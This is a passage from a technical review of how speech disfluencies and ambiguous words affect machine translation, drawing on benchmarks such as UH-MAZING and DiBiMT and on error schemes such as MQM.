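The most direct evidence about translation comes from UH-MAZING, a benchmark that Züfle and colleagues introduced in August 2026 and used in their comparison of systems on telephone speech. They picked 80 Switchboard utterances by hand, each with several disfluencies, for a total of 25 minutes of audio. The utterances range from 17 to 212 words and average about 65 words and nearly six disfluencies, so the speech is considerably more broken than most.

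Paid online workers translated every utterance, including its disfluencies, into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, French, German, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, for a total of 640 translations. They marked the disfluent words, and a second person for each language checked and corrected the result. Translators could not simply copy a disfluency into the same place in another language. Discourse markers such as "you know" kept the same grammatical context in fewer than 8% of cases in every language.

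The Switchboard annotations divide disfluencies into three types: filled pauses and other interjections, discourse markers, and "edited" words, which speakers abandon or replace. To find out which type harms translation, Züfle and colleagues removed all the marked disfluencies from the transcripts, then put the types back in various combinations. They had four models (Llama, Tower, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) translate each version from text alone. The table shows the procedure applied to the sentence about the meeting. Its last column gives the change in COMET-Kiwi, a learned score from 0 to 100.

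| What goes back into the transcript | Resulting sentence | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The meeting is on Thursday. | (baseline) |
| Filled pause | The meeting is on, uh, Thursday. | None measurable |
| Discourse marker | The meeting is on, I mean, Thursday. | None measurable |
| Withdrawn word | The meeting is on Tuesday, Thursday. | 3 to 4 points lower |
| Everything | The meeting is on Tuesday, uh, I mean, Thursday. | 3 to 4 points lower |

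A loss of three to four points is noticeable. It is about the gap between Llama (72.3) and Tower (75.7) when they translated the full human transcripts into Spanish. The loss was about the same whether or not the fillers and markers were also put back in. Phrases such as "I mean" therefore don't seem to have helped the models much in recognising a correction, though many of the withdrawn words had no such phrase.

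### How far to trust the three to four points

COMET-Kiwi scores a translation by comparing it with the source text, and it was trained mostly on fluent text. When Züfle and colleagues put the withdrawn words back, they changed the source as well as the translation, so the score could fall for reasons unrelated to how well the translation serves the reader. If a model correctly writes only "Thursday", it leaves out a word that is in the source. If it reproduces the whole repair, its translation is clumsier than the text COMET-Kiwi was trained on. Either translation might lose points even though it gives the reader the right day.

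Filled pauses also make a source untidy but don't lower the score, which counts against the idea that the score penalises any disfluent source. However, dropping "uh" from a translation loses no content, while dropping "Tuesday" does. A cleaner test would keep the translation fixed while changing the source, or have people judge whether a reader would learn the right day. Züfle and colleagues collected human ratings, but they report them for whole systems, not for each type of disfluency.

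The score also correlates only modestly with human judgements of meaning, at 0.33 on the benchmark's translations (Kendall's τ, a measure of how often two rankings agree). It ranked two translations of an utterance in the same order as people did about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.35 on conference talks. This fell to 0.29 when an automatic transcript of the talk replaced the human one, although the translations and human ratings stayed the same, so errors in the source text alone can distort the score. Averaging over many translations cancels random error, but not a consistent bias towards fluent text.

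The small sample is another weakness. Four models and eight languages give 2,560 translations of each version of the transcripts, but they all come from the same 80 utterances, so a few very garbled ones could account for much of the drop. One supposedly fluent transcript in the baseline also still contains "the old, whe-, I like the old Rolling Stones". Leftovers like this would make the measured loss slightly too small.

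The edited words also include plain repetitions, such as "It would, it would be pirated", which cannot mislead anyone about the facts. *VocalBench-DF* (2025), a benchmark of LLMs that take speech as input, found that repeated words affected these models only slightly. If the same is true of translation, the corrections in the sample may have lowered the score by much more than three to four points each. The average combines repetitions and corrections, so it cannot confirm this or show how often a model translated a withdrawn word as if the speaker had meant it.

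Evidence from outside translation supports the ranking of the types. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants on 100 recordings of people making requests, such as asking for a flight to New York and then changing it to Boston. An assistant passed only if it used exactly the right software tools and details, so using the withdrawn city counted as a failure.

| System | Passed, requests with fillers (%) | Passed, requests with self-corrections (%) |
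|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| Grok | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Whisper transcript, then GPT-4o | 44.8 | 17.6 |

The system that worked from a transcript lost the most, and GPT-Realtime, which takes in the sound directly, lost very little. Gemini Live and Grok also take in sound directly, so that alone was not enough to keep losses small. The self-correction scores are all multiples of one seventeenth, so they appear to rest on only 17 recordings, and 17.6% would be three of them. The requests with corrections also differed from the others in content and may have been harder for that reason.

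In two quite different tests, corrections did more harm than fillers. How much corrections harm translation is much less certain, and the models in both tests are already weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### What speech recognition leaves for the translator

The experiment by disfluency type used human transcripts, but a cascade has to work from automatic ones, and recognisers treat disfluencies very differently. Züfle and colleagues measured this on the UH-MAZING recordings using Teleki and colleagues' method, which calculates the share of each disfluency type missing from the transcript.

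| Recogniser | Withdrawn words missing (%) | Interjections missing (%) | Discourse markers missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 92 | 80 | 69 |
| Whisper | 86 | 71 | 32 |
| Canary | 68 | 64 | 26 |
| Gemini | 28 | 18 | 6 |

A recogniser can help the translator by dropping the withdrawn words. If Whisper turns the pharmacist's sentence into "take three tablets", the translator never sees the mistake. The worst transcript of "The meeting is on Tuesday, uh, Thursday" keeps both days but loses the "uh". If Whisper dropped withdrawn words and fillers independently, it would produce that transcript about 10% of the time (14% × 71%), and Canary would do so about 20% of the time. The two are probably not independent, since a recogniser that drops one is likely to drop the other, which would make this transcript rarer. However, many withdrawn words are repetitions, which are easy to drop, so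 real corrections may survive more often than these percentages suggest.

Recognisers also drop words the speaker meant to keep. Disfluent words made up only 69% of the words missing from Whisper's transcripts and 64% of those missing from Canary's. The rest include words the recogniser misheard. Whisper's transcripts were about equally far from a verbatim record (a word error rate of 20%) and from a cleaned one (22%), so a translation system designed for either kind will sometimes receive text that doesn't match.

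Indian languages have the same problem. In the podcasts and interviews that Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) studied in *Mind the Pause*, about 30% of sentences contained a disfluency. They conclude that disfluencies often remain in the transcript even with a strong speech recogniser.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, November 2026) examines how errors affect the words around them. The study used about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with good microphones. The recogniser was CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to write down filled pauses. It made 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the transcripts. Wrong words made up 59% of the errors, missing words 37% and added words 4%.

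About 30% of the deletions, roughly 150 in 65 minutes of speech, fell at disfluencies. Many would do no harm, such as a lost "um" or one half of a repetition. Harrington and colleagues did not grade deletions by their effect on meaning, so we do not know how many removed something a translator needed.

Some of their examples show a worse outcome, in which the recogniser turned a broken-off sentence into a smooth one with a different meaning.

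| What the speaker said | What the recogniser wrote |
|---|---|
| I don't know- pop culture is- | I don't know what pop culture is |
| I were like- just messing about | I don't like just messing about |
| You can't see- send uh read receipts | You can't see him send uh read receipts |
| You can get Ur- do Urdu in Bradford | You can do it in Brazil |

A recogniser looks for a likely sequence of words that matches the sounds. A complete sentence is usually likelier than an abandoned one, so the recogniser may wrongly complete a sentence the speaker abandoned. Such errors are hard to notice. Harrington and colleagues found that 26.5% of the wrong words in their transcripts fitted the sentence and resembled what the speaker had said, but changed the meaning. They tested one recogniser on 13 men with regional accents, and it may do better with other speakers. They may also have undercounted errors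 slightly, because they made their reference transcripts by correcting the recogniser's output and found that they kept overlooking some.

In the transcript "I don't know what pop culture is", the speaker gave up on one sentence and started another. The words form a single complete sentence, so a translator has no reason to suspect an interruption, and an accurate translation will wrongly have him say that he doesn't know what pop culture is.

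## Should a translation remove the speaker's hesitations and corrections?

Speech recognisers drop some disfluencies by accident, and developers can remove others on purpose with a program that cleans the transcript before translation. Whether they should depends on who will use the translation. A pharmacy customer wants the final number of tablets, while a court may want to know that a witness first gave a different number. Cleaning the transcript raises translation scores, but part of the gain comes from how researchers score translations.

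### Why clean the transcript first

Most translation systems learn from written text, and a cleaned transcript resembles written text more than a raw one does. *DISCO* (Bhat, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya, 2023) gives an example of translation without cleaning, in which Google's translator turned a hesitant French request into "I want I want uh record a uh video on instagram". An English reader can work out what the speaker wanted with some effort.

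Cleaning helps more when the speaker changes a fact. Someone told a digital assistant in German *30 nein 50 minuten joggen starten*, asking for 30, no, 50 minutes of jogging. NLLB translated the raw sentence as "30 no 50 minutes start jogging" and the cleaned one as "Start running for 50 minutes". Only the second translation makes clear that the speaker settled on 50.

### How programs remove disfluencies

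Carter and Rayner, in *The Speech-Language Interface in the Spoken Language Translator*, describe a 1994 system that translated spoken English questions about flights into Swedish and French. A rule-based program looked for words with the same root, such as "do" and "does", but ignored numbers because people often repeat digits on purpose. It then compared stretches of text that began and ended with the same words. In "I want to go from Boston no from Denver to Boston on Tuesday", it compared "from Boston" with "from Denver to Boston".

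The program added two points for each word the stretches shared and subtracted one for each word it had to skip. "From" and "Boston" added four points, "Denver" and "to" subtracted two, and "no" added one as a known correction word. The total was three points, and the program proposed deleting "from Boston no".

The system kept both versions of the sentence, analysed the grammar and meaning of each, and translated the one that scored better. It did not delete words immediately because ordinary wording can resemble a repair, as the repeated digits in "flight four four oh oh" do.

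In 4,615 sentences, the program proposed 135 corrections. Of these, 89 were real repairs, 41 were false alarms, and five could not be classified from the words alone. The later analysis chose the right correction for 77 of the real repairs and accepted only two of the false alarms. However, the sentences were accurate transcripts that the developers had also used to design the rules. On the output of a speech recogniser, the system accepted noticeably more false corrections.

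Later programs learn from examples. A *tagger* is a neural network that labels each word as fluent or disfluent, and a program then deletes the disfluent ones. Bhat and colleagues trained taggers on more than 12,000 things people had said to digital assistants in English, French, German and Hindi, each paired with a version an annotator had cleaned. Their best taggers scored between 93.0 and 97.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of disfluent words found with the share of deletions that were right. The sentences averaged only seven to ten words, so they were much easier to clean than a telephone conversation.

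Deletion does not always leave a grammatical sentence. *Mind the Pause*, the study of Indian-language speech, therefore adds a second step. A tagger marks the disfluent words, and an LLM with 3 billion parameters then rewrites the sentence using those marks. During training, the researchers penalised the model for giving probability to the marked words:

total loss = usual loss + 0.3 × average of −log(1 − s)

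where s is the probability the model gives to marked words at each position. The penalty is close to zero when s is 0.01 and rises to 2.3 when s is 0.9.

On real Hindi transcripts, this model's output scored 91.1 BLEU against human-cleaned text, compared with 87.2 for GPT-4o with two examples in its prompt and 70.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o did better on real Bengali and Marathi transcripts. *Mind the Pause* also shows that artificial test data can overstate a tagger's accuracy. When researchers had inserted the disfluencies into written text, the tagger labelled every word correctly in 84% to 86% of sentences. On real speech, it did so in 63% of Hindi sentences, 50% of Marathi ones and 33% of Bengali ones.

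A speech recogniser can also remove hesitations and corrections itself. *End-to-End Speech Recognition and Disfluency Removal* (2020) trained recognisers to write fluent text directly from the audio. These recognisers made fewer errors on the words speakers meant to keep than recognisers followed by a separate disfluency detector. Recognisers that removed nothing made even fewer, which suggests that both methods of removal lose some intended words.

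### What cleaning does to translation scores

Bhat and colleagues had NLLB translate the same sentences with and without cleaning. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Input | Hindi to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Cleaned by a tagger | 42.6 | 41.9 |
| Cleaned by people | 43.5 | 42.1 |

The tagger helped almost as much as human cleaning. Removing fillers helped most, adding 10.6 points in Hindi and 13.3 in German, while removing corrections added 6.6 and 11.8. The German breakdown needs some caution, because the gain is at least nine points for every type of disfluency but less than five for the whole set.

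Bhat and colleagues found a large gain from removing fillers, whereas fillers had no measurable effect on COMET-Kiwi in the experiment by Züfle and colleagues. The reference translations explain much of the difference. Bhat and colleagues' references are translations of the cleaned sentences, so BLEU penalizes every "uh" in the output heavily. If the reference is "Start running for 50 minutes" and a system writes "Start running for uh 50 minutes", the reader loses no information, but only three of the output's five two-word sequences match the reference, along with one of its four three-word sequences and none of its three four-word sequences.

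*Mind the Pause* reports smaller differences for translation between Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. On 100 automatic transcripts of real speech, two LLMs of 3 billion parameters scored 2.0 to 4.7 BLEU points lower when the disfluencies were left in. The study concludes that its cleaning method recovers most of this loss, but it gives translation scores only for disfluent and fluent input, not for transcripts cleaned by the method, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Larger models may lose less to disfluencies.

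Older work on Spanish telephone calls shows most clearly how much a translation's score depends on the reference. In *Towards Fluent Translations from Disfluent Speech*, Salesky, Burger and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to remove the callers' disfluencies from English translations that had reproduced them. The average length fell from 11.3 words to 8.2, and about one utterance in ten contained only disfluencies.

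The researchers then trained a neural network on the original translations. Its output scored 33.3 BLEU against the original references and 20.7 against the cleaned ones. The original human translations scored 20.8 against the cleaned references, so a flawless translation that kept every "um" would have scored about the same as the network's. Training on cleaned translations raised the network's score against the cleaned references to 28.0.

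A year later, *Fluent Translations from Disfluent Speech in End-to-End Speech Translation* (Salesky, Sperber and Waibel, 2019) repeated the comparison with systems that translated directly from the audio. Which system scored better depended on the reference translation used.

| System trained on | BLEU, original references | BLEU, cleaned references |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 19.6 | 13.5 |
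| Cleaned translations | 17.0 | 14.6 |

BLEU penalizes an output shorter than its reference by multiplying its score by e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Translations from the system trained on cleaned text were 13% shorter, which gives a penalty of 0.86. Without the penalty, that system's score rises from 17.0 to 19.8, about level with the other system's 19.6. Its lower score on the original references therefore came almost entirely from its shorter output, which it was trained to produce. On METEOR, which accepts synonyms and gives more weight to completeness, the two systems tied at 23.1 against the cleaned references.

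### When cleaning deletes meaning

Carter and Rayner considered a false correction a more serious error than a missed repair because it is more likely to confuse the user. A false correction removes something the speaker meant without showing that anything is gone, whereas a missed repair leaves both versions in the text, and a careful reader can often choose between them.

Bhat and colleagues' taggers made several errors of this kind, despite their high scores. One deleted "20minute" from a request to log "a 20minute 2mile walk walk", apparently treating the distance as a correction of the time. Another mistook *hd* for a hesitation and removed it from a French request for a high-definition video. A German speaker asking for a wide-angle video said *weitwinkel* ("wide-angle") twice. The tagger removed both instances, and NLLB produced "Make a video". From the uncleaned sentence, NLLB produced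 "So make a wide angle video", which is clumsier but correct.

Lists of filler words carry a similar risk, especially across languages. English "um" is a hesitation, but German *um* means "at" before a clock time. A filter that deleted it everywhere would damage *ich muss um öhh 1830 am flughafen sein* ("I have to be at the airport at, uh, 18:30"). Bhat and colleagues' German tagger correctly removed *öhh* from this sentence and kept *um*. Even within one language a list is not enough, since "so" and "oh" are disfluencies in some sentences and meaningful in others.

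Simple filtering doesn't help much either. When Salesky and colleagues deleted fillers and repetitions from the output of the system trained on the original translations, its BLEU score against the cleaned references stayed at 13.5. A second network that rewrote the output raised the score to 14.4.

LLMs differ in how much they delete from a transcript. *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in LLMs*, by Teleki, Janjur and colleagues, found that OpenAI's frontier GPT models removed a reasonable amount, while small models tended to leave too much in or do poorly overall. Two models that reason before answering, o4-mini and a version of Phi-4, removed too much. A developer who expects a reasoning model to clean a transcript more carefully may therefore get one that reads more smoothly but is missing more of its content.

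### What hesitations tell a listener

Züfle and colleagues argue that disfluencies carry information about how a speaker feels, and that the listener should interpret it, not the translator. To test whether disfluencies carry this information, they presented the 80 English telephone utterances from their benchmark in three forms: the recording, a full transcript and a transcript without disfluencies. Each of 18 raters judged 40 utterances, seeing each in only one form, and three people rated each form of each utterance. The raters named up to five emotions the speaker conveyed and scored the intensity of each from 0 to 5.

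Seven of eight basic emotions came across as more intense in the cleaned transcript than in the recording. Most of the rise in anger came from losing the voice, which added 0.23 points between the recording and the full transcript. Sadness and fear rose more from losing the disfluencies, which added 0.29 and 0.21 points between the full transcript and the cleaned one.

The largest shift was for a remark about pirated goods. Negative emotions made up 23% of the emotions raters named after hearing it, 60% after reading the full transcript and 94% after reading the cleaned one. Losing the voice therefore accounts for 37 points of the 71-point increase, and losing the disfluencies for 34. The effect of the disfluencies is clearer for a rambling remark about self-improvement seminars, where the share of negative emotions was 7% for both the recording and the full transcript but 75% for the cleaned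 text.

These are the extremes among 80 utterances, and only three people rated each version. Across all of them, the effects were small.

| Version | Share of emotions named that were negative (%) | Average intensity of negative emotions (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 30 | 2.49 |
| Full transcript | 39 | 2.68 |
| Cleaned transcript | 34 | 2.78 |

Whether a rater heard or read an utterance, and in which form, accounted for about 1% of the variation in emotional intensity. Its association with the share of negative emotions was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the disfluencies made negative emotions slightly more intense but less frequent, so the claim that this makes speakers sound more negative is only partly supported.

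Raters agreed on whether an utterance was mainly negative, neutral or positive 67% of the time for cleaned text and about 61% of the time for the other two versions. Züfle and colleagues take this as a sign that disfluencies affect interpretation, but it could equally mean that disfluent speech is harder to read. The study also involved no translation, so it leaves open whether a hesitation that sounds thoughtful in English might sound evasive in another language.

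### Getting a system to keep them

By default, systems tend to drop disfluencies. In translations of the telephone speech, annotators found 1,098 places where a system had left out a disfluency and 446 where it had added one or replaced one with a different type. Züfle and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining.

The first was an added instruction to keep fillers, repetitions and hesitations. Measured by chrF against the disfluent references, this had little effect on Tower and lowered Llama's score by up to 17 points. Gemini improved in every language. Its biggest gain, from 15.9 to 54.5 when translating audio into Hindi, probably did not come from keeping hesitations. Its COMET-Kiwi score was about 70 with and without the instruction, so the run without it may have produced Hindi in the wrong script or failed in some similar way.

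When Gemini translated automatic transcripts into Spanish, the instruction also raised its chrF score from 60.5 to 66.2 but lowered its COMET-Kiwi score from 76.3 to 72.1. Part of the fall may be because COMET-Kiwi was trained on mostly fluent text, but a model may also translate the rest less well when it has to reproduce every "uh".

Example translations worked better. The prompt included two disfluent utterances with their human translations, chosen at random from the rest of the benchmark. For Tower, working from human transcripts, this raised chrF by up to five points and changed COMET by less than 0.2. Beam search improved overall quality but helped less with the disfluencies. Choosing words more randomly made the translations worse. A user who wants hesitations kept should therefore give the model a couple of examples as well as asking, although neither method made the systems reliable.

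### Which uses call for which policy

Züfle and colleagues favour fluent output for live captions and simultaneous interpreting, and full output for meetings and dubbing. The other rows of the table extend their reasoning.

| Use | Hesitations and corrections | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live captions, simultaneous interpreting | Remove | The audience has little time to read or listen |
| Commands to a digital assistant | Remove | The assistant has to act on one instruction |
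| Multilingual meetings | Keep | They signal doubt and whose turn it is to speak |
| Dubbing | Keep | Without them, a speaker can seem surer than he or she was |
| Testimony | Keep | A change of answer may itself be evidence |
| A doctor's instructions to a patient | Remove | The patient needs one dose |
| A patient's account to a doctor | Keep | Wavering over a dose may mean the patient doesn't know it |

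In a medical interview, whether to remove hesitations and corrections depends on who is speaking. Fillers and corrections can also be treated differently. A translator can drop every "uh" from a patient's account but keep "two, no, three tablets", which takes hardly any longer to read and preserves the part that matters to the doctor.

No single translation of the pharmacist's "take two, no, three tablets" is correct for every purpose. The customer needs only the corrected dose, *Tome tres comprimidos* ("take three tablets"). If the customer later sues over a wrong dose, the court needs *Tome dos, no, tres comprimidos*, which shows that the pharmacist first said two. That version is risky for the customer because losing the second comma changes it to "take two, not three tablets." An automatic metric that uses only one of these translations as its reference will score the other lower.

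## Which kinds of error recur across studies?

Wrong senses and missing words appear in most of the schemes researchers use to classify translation errors. Researchers often define their own categories, so the same mistake can have several names. For example, if a pharmacist corrects "two" to "three" but the translation still reads *Tome dos comprimidos* ("Take two tablets"), one annotator might call this a mistranslation because the number is wrong, while another might call it an omission because the right number is missing.

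### What happens to ambiguous words

Martelli and colleagues read the translations of DiBiMT's sentences and found four patterns of error. The first is the disambiguation error, as when Google Translate rendered "The pitcher delivered the ball" in Dutch with *leverde af*, a verb for delivering goods, when the sentence means that the pitcher threw the ball.

In an omission, the translation leaves the word out. M2M100 turned "We drew last time we played" into the Italian for "The last time we played", which is grammatical but omits the result. Some omissions do little harm, as when DeepL and Google Translate both reduced "She needed a fix of chocolate" to the Bulgarian for "She needed chocolate".

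In some errors, the system copies a source word instead of translating it. For example, M2M100 ended its German version of "You'd better back up these files" with the English "backup". German has borrowed the noun *Backup*, but the verb is *sichern*.

A hallucination is a translation that expresses none of the source word's senses. For example, M2M100 translated the statement that a soldier "acquitted herself well in battle" into Italian as a statement that she enjoyed the battle. Some hallucinated words don't exist, such as *Alternatazione*, the small LLM Phi-3-mini's Italian translation of "alternation".

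Martelli and colleagues did not count how often each pattern occurred. DiBiMT's accuracy score doesn't provide those counts either, because most omitted, copied or invented words match neither its good nor its bad translations. Its error rates therefore cover almost only disambiguation errors.

### What happens to disfluent speech

In Züfle and colleagues' study, annotators marked 3,154 error spans (stretches of faulty text) in four systems' translations of the UH-MAZING telephone conversations. General errors (1,543) and errors in handling disfluencies (1,549) were almost equally common, and 62 spans fitted neither group.

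Incorrect language, missing content and deleted disfluencies made up nearly three-quarters of all spans. Deleted disfluencies were the largest category, with 1,098 spans, compared with 446 for extra disfluencies and disfluencies of the wrong type combined.

Of the four systems, only Tower translated from text. Canary, Phi-4 and Gemini worked directly from the recording. Tower's typical error was incorrect language, not deletion. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, scored Tower's Spanish translations 78 out of 100 for preserving the disfluent style and Canary's 40. The high count of deletions is therefore weaker evidence about text-to-text translation than about systems that translate from audio.

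### What people mark in ordinary text

DiBiMT and UH-MAZING use deliberately difficult material. *On nature and causes of observed MT errors* (Popović, 2021) analyses more ordinary text, including English user reviews translated into Croatian and Serbian and TED talks translated into German. Amazon, Bing and Google were among the systems that translated the reviews. Evaluators had highlighted whatever they thought was wrong, without a list of error types to choose from. Popović then looked for a plausible explanation of each error and identified 26 phenomena.

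For the reviews, evaluators first read only the translation and marked what was hard to understand. They then compared it with the English and marked what had the wrong meaning. The table gives results for six of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Share of all errors of meaning (%) | Affected words marked as major errors of meaning (%) | Words with the wrong meaning that the same evaluator had found comprehensible (%) |
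|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 17.6 | 32.0 | 24.3 |
| Ambiguous source word | 11.2 | 48.2 | 27.8 |
| Noun phrase | 7.7 | 35.5 | 24.1 |
| Mistranslation | 4.4 | 68.5 | 29.3 |
| Omission | 2.9 | 53.7 | 81.7 |
| Untranslated word | 2.1 | 73.2 | 11.1 |

"Rephrasing" covers groups of words that a system translated too literally or reworded badly. For example, "it does a good job of protecting" was translated word for word as *to radi dobar posao štititi* instead of *dobro štiti* ("protects well"). Ambiguous words made up 11% of the errors in the reviews and 13% in the talks. More than a quarter of the meaning errors in the reviews fitted none of the 26 phenomena, partly because evaluators had different preferences.

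### Causes and symptoms

Popović's list includes both causes, such as an "ambiguous source word" in the original, and symptoms, such as an "omission" in the translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the standard scheme for marking errors, separates the two. *MQM Terminology*, a working list hosted by the web standards body W3C, gives every error a type, a severity and a root cause.

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) lists seven main dimensions in MQM. Accuracy is the most relevant here, and it includes mistranslation, omission and addition. A 2018 draft from W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* also lists untranslated text, over-translation and under-translation under accuracy. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines over-translation as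 adding unwarranted detail and under-translation as being too vague. A system that translates "brother" as *gege* (older brother) when the English gives no ages has over-translated.

The same difficulty can lead to different errors. In "The dog's laps were warm and wet", "laps" means licks. Many systems omitted the word and wrote that the dog was warm and wet, while GPT-4 wrote in Italian that its paws were. Newer systems also make different errors on the same sentence. The French slang sentence *Tu as tout whippin* means "You're mixing everything up". Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it as "You've gone crazy", while DeepSeek V4 Pro left "whippin" untranslated and wrote "You've got everything whippin".

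The same error can also have several causes. A word may be missing because it was ambiguous, like "drew", or because it belonged to a noun phrase that the system could not handle, as when one translation in Popović's data reduced "grill cover" to *roštilj* ("grill"). In a cascade, the recogniser may have dropped the word before translation, or a developer may have removed it on purpose. Explaining the word's meaning would help only if ambiguity caused the omission.

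In the Last Translation Benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues label what makes each source text difficult to translate, not the errors in the translations. A text can have several labels. Besides polysemy, the labels include collocation, or which words usually go together (319 examples); false friends, which are words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning (295); and lexical gradation, or differences of intensity (138). In one example of gradation, a Hausa sentence describes torrential rain, but GPT-5.4 Mini wrote that "the rain falls in patches". The taxonomy has no label for disfluency.

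The table lines up the five schemes. The matches are approximate, and a dash means that a scheme's main categories include nothing close.

| Fault in the translation | DiBiMT | UH-MAZING | Popović | MQM | Related difficulty in the Last Translation Benchmark | Input where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for another sense | Disambiguation error | — | Ambiguity | Mistranslation | Polysemy, subject field | Ambiguous words |
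| Near-synonym that doesn't fit | — | — | Rephrasing, in part | Over- or under-translation, style | Collocation, gradation, style | Near-synonyms |
| Word or clause missing | Omission | Missing content | Omission | Omission | — | Ambiguous words, self-corrections |
| Source word copied | Untranslated source word | — | Untranslated | Untranslated | — | Ambiguous words, near-synonyms |
| Word unrelated to the source | Hallucination | — | Hallucination, non-existing word | Mistranslation, addition | — | Ambiguous words, near-synonyms |
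| Hesitation or withdrawn word missing | — | Deletion | — | Omission, unless the instructions allow it | — | Self-corrections |
| Hesitation added or changed | — | Extra disfluency, type mismatch | — | Addition, mistranslation | — | Self-corrections |
| Withdrawn word translated as if the speaker meant it | — | — | — | Mistranslation | — | Self-corrections |

Only MQM's very broad "mistranslation" covers the last row, the pharmacist's case, so none of these studies can show how often a system gives the reader a number or a day that the speaker took back. Near-synonyms also fit these categories badly. MQM comes closest, but its annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a poorly chosen word is a mistranslation, an over-translation or a matter of style.

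### A common reading replaces a rare one

The evidence for this pattern is strongest for ambiguous words. On the DiBiMT benchmark, about three-quarters of the wrong senses that systems chose were more common than the right one. For a sentence about rain that "washed out" a cricket match, one of the OPUS systems wrote in Bulgarian that the rain had washed the game away. The Last Translation Benchmark shows newer systems making the same kind of error. In its French example, a speaker says that Aloïs is no longer *mon pain*, which is slang for "my crush". Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro both translated this as Aloïs "isn't my bread anymore".

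Speech recognisers make a similar substitution when they turn a broken-off sentence into a more likely complete one, such as "I don't know what pop culture is". The two errors are only partly alike, because a recogniser chooses between sequences of words, while a translation system chooses between meanings.

A preference for more common words explains less about errors with near-synonyms. In the test by Barua and colleagues, the candidate words were about equally common, so this preference could hardly account for GPT-4's errors.

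### Difficult material goes missing

Omission appears in every scheme that classifies translations, and it persists in recent LLMs. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by systems including Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Omission or truncation was the most common major error, but most of the cases were Grok's, with 48. Gemini's most frequent major error was confusing who did what, with six cases, and GPT-5.5 made only a few major errors, of several kinds.

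*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested whether models could translate by following a formal grammar. Most of GPT-5's errors were wrong words, copied source words or omissions. These are also three of the four error patterns in DiBiMT, so they are evidently not limited to ambiguous words.

Popović's figure for omissions, 2.9% of the errors of meaning, looks low by comparison. It is an underestimate because evaluators usually added a single mark for a whole missing phrase. The TED talk evaluators were told not to mark omissions at all.

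It is less clear how often systems leave something out *because* it is difficult. "Drew" and "laps" are plausible cases, since the systems translated the rest of the sentence. But systems may drop disfluencies such as "uh" because they learned to do so from tidy training text, rather than because of any difficulty.

### Fluent wording hides the error

MQM's definitions help to explain why readers can miss these errors. Readers can judge fluency from the translation alone, but they need the source to judge accuracy. If a translation omits a clause but still reads smoothly, it has no fluency error, so they may not notice the omission.

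Popović's results support this for omissions. Evaluators had found the translation comprehensible in 82% of the places where they later marked an omission. They marked 54% of omissions as major errors when they could see the English, but only 22% when they could not.

Wrong senses are easier to notice. Evaluators missed 28% of the errors with ambiguous words, slightly below the 34% for all errors of meaning. A wrong sense often makes the sentence odd, as with "isn't my bread anymore", and the evaluators could compare it with the rest of the review. Untranslated words (11% missed) and non-existent words (4%) were the easiest to spot.

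A fluent mistranslation is hardest to notice when the wrong meaning is also plausible. One reviewer praised something that "gets his little gray cells working", meaning that it makes him think, but the translation meant that he was working on his little gray cells.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The studies cover different languages and kinds of text. Errors in names of people, places and products made up 4.6% of the meaning errors in the Croatian and Serbian reviews but 0.07% of the errors in the German talks. Wrong grammatical case was also more common in the two Slavic languages, which have more case endings than German. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* argues that MQM lacks categories for problems specific to East Asian languages and gives too little guidance on what counts as an omission.

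The systems also differ in age. Popović's are from about 2020, DiBiMT's are from 2020 to 2024, and the Last Translation Benchmark includes models released in 2026. Copied and non-existent words were typical of DiBiMT's smaller systems, so they probably make up a smaller share of errors now. Wrong senses and omissions still occur in the strongest recent models, but the studies don't show whether they are now a larger share of fewer errors.

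The choice of test material matters even more. DiBiMT favours rare senses, the Last Translation Benchmark keeps texts that most systems failed to translate correctly, and Züfle and colleagues chose utterances with several disfluencies. The reviews Popović studied were not chosen for difficulty, so they are the best guide to how much ambiguous words contribute to errors in everyday text. The 11% figure is a share of the errors, not the rate at which systems mistranslate ambiguous words, because Popović did not count the ambiguous words that systems translated correctly.

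Deletion counts as an error in UH-MAZING only because the annotators were judging how well a translation preserved disfluencies. Without the 1,098 deletions, 2,056 spans remain, and the share of general errors rises from 49% to 75%. If the annotators had been judging live captions, which usually leave hesitations out, they would also have had to mark every "uh" that a system kept. W3C's definition of accuracy permits any differences that the translation instructions authorise, so the same translation can be right in one study and wrong in another that uses different instructions.

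Annotators disagree even when they follow the same instructions. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured how closely people's error marks matched on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on the location of errors was at most 0.51. When the category also had to match, agreement was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions. Lommel and colleagues argue that such disagreement comes from the ambiguity of language, not from poorly qualified annotators. If two studies' shares of omissions differ by a few percentage points, the difference may therefore reflect who marked the errors rather than how the systems translate.

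## Can scores, checks or readers catch these errors?

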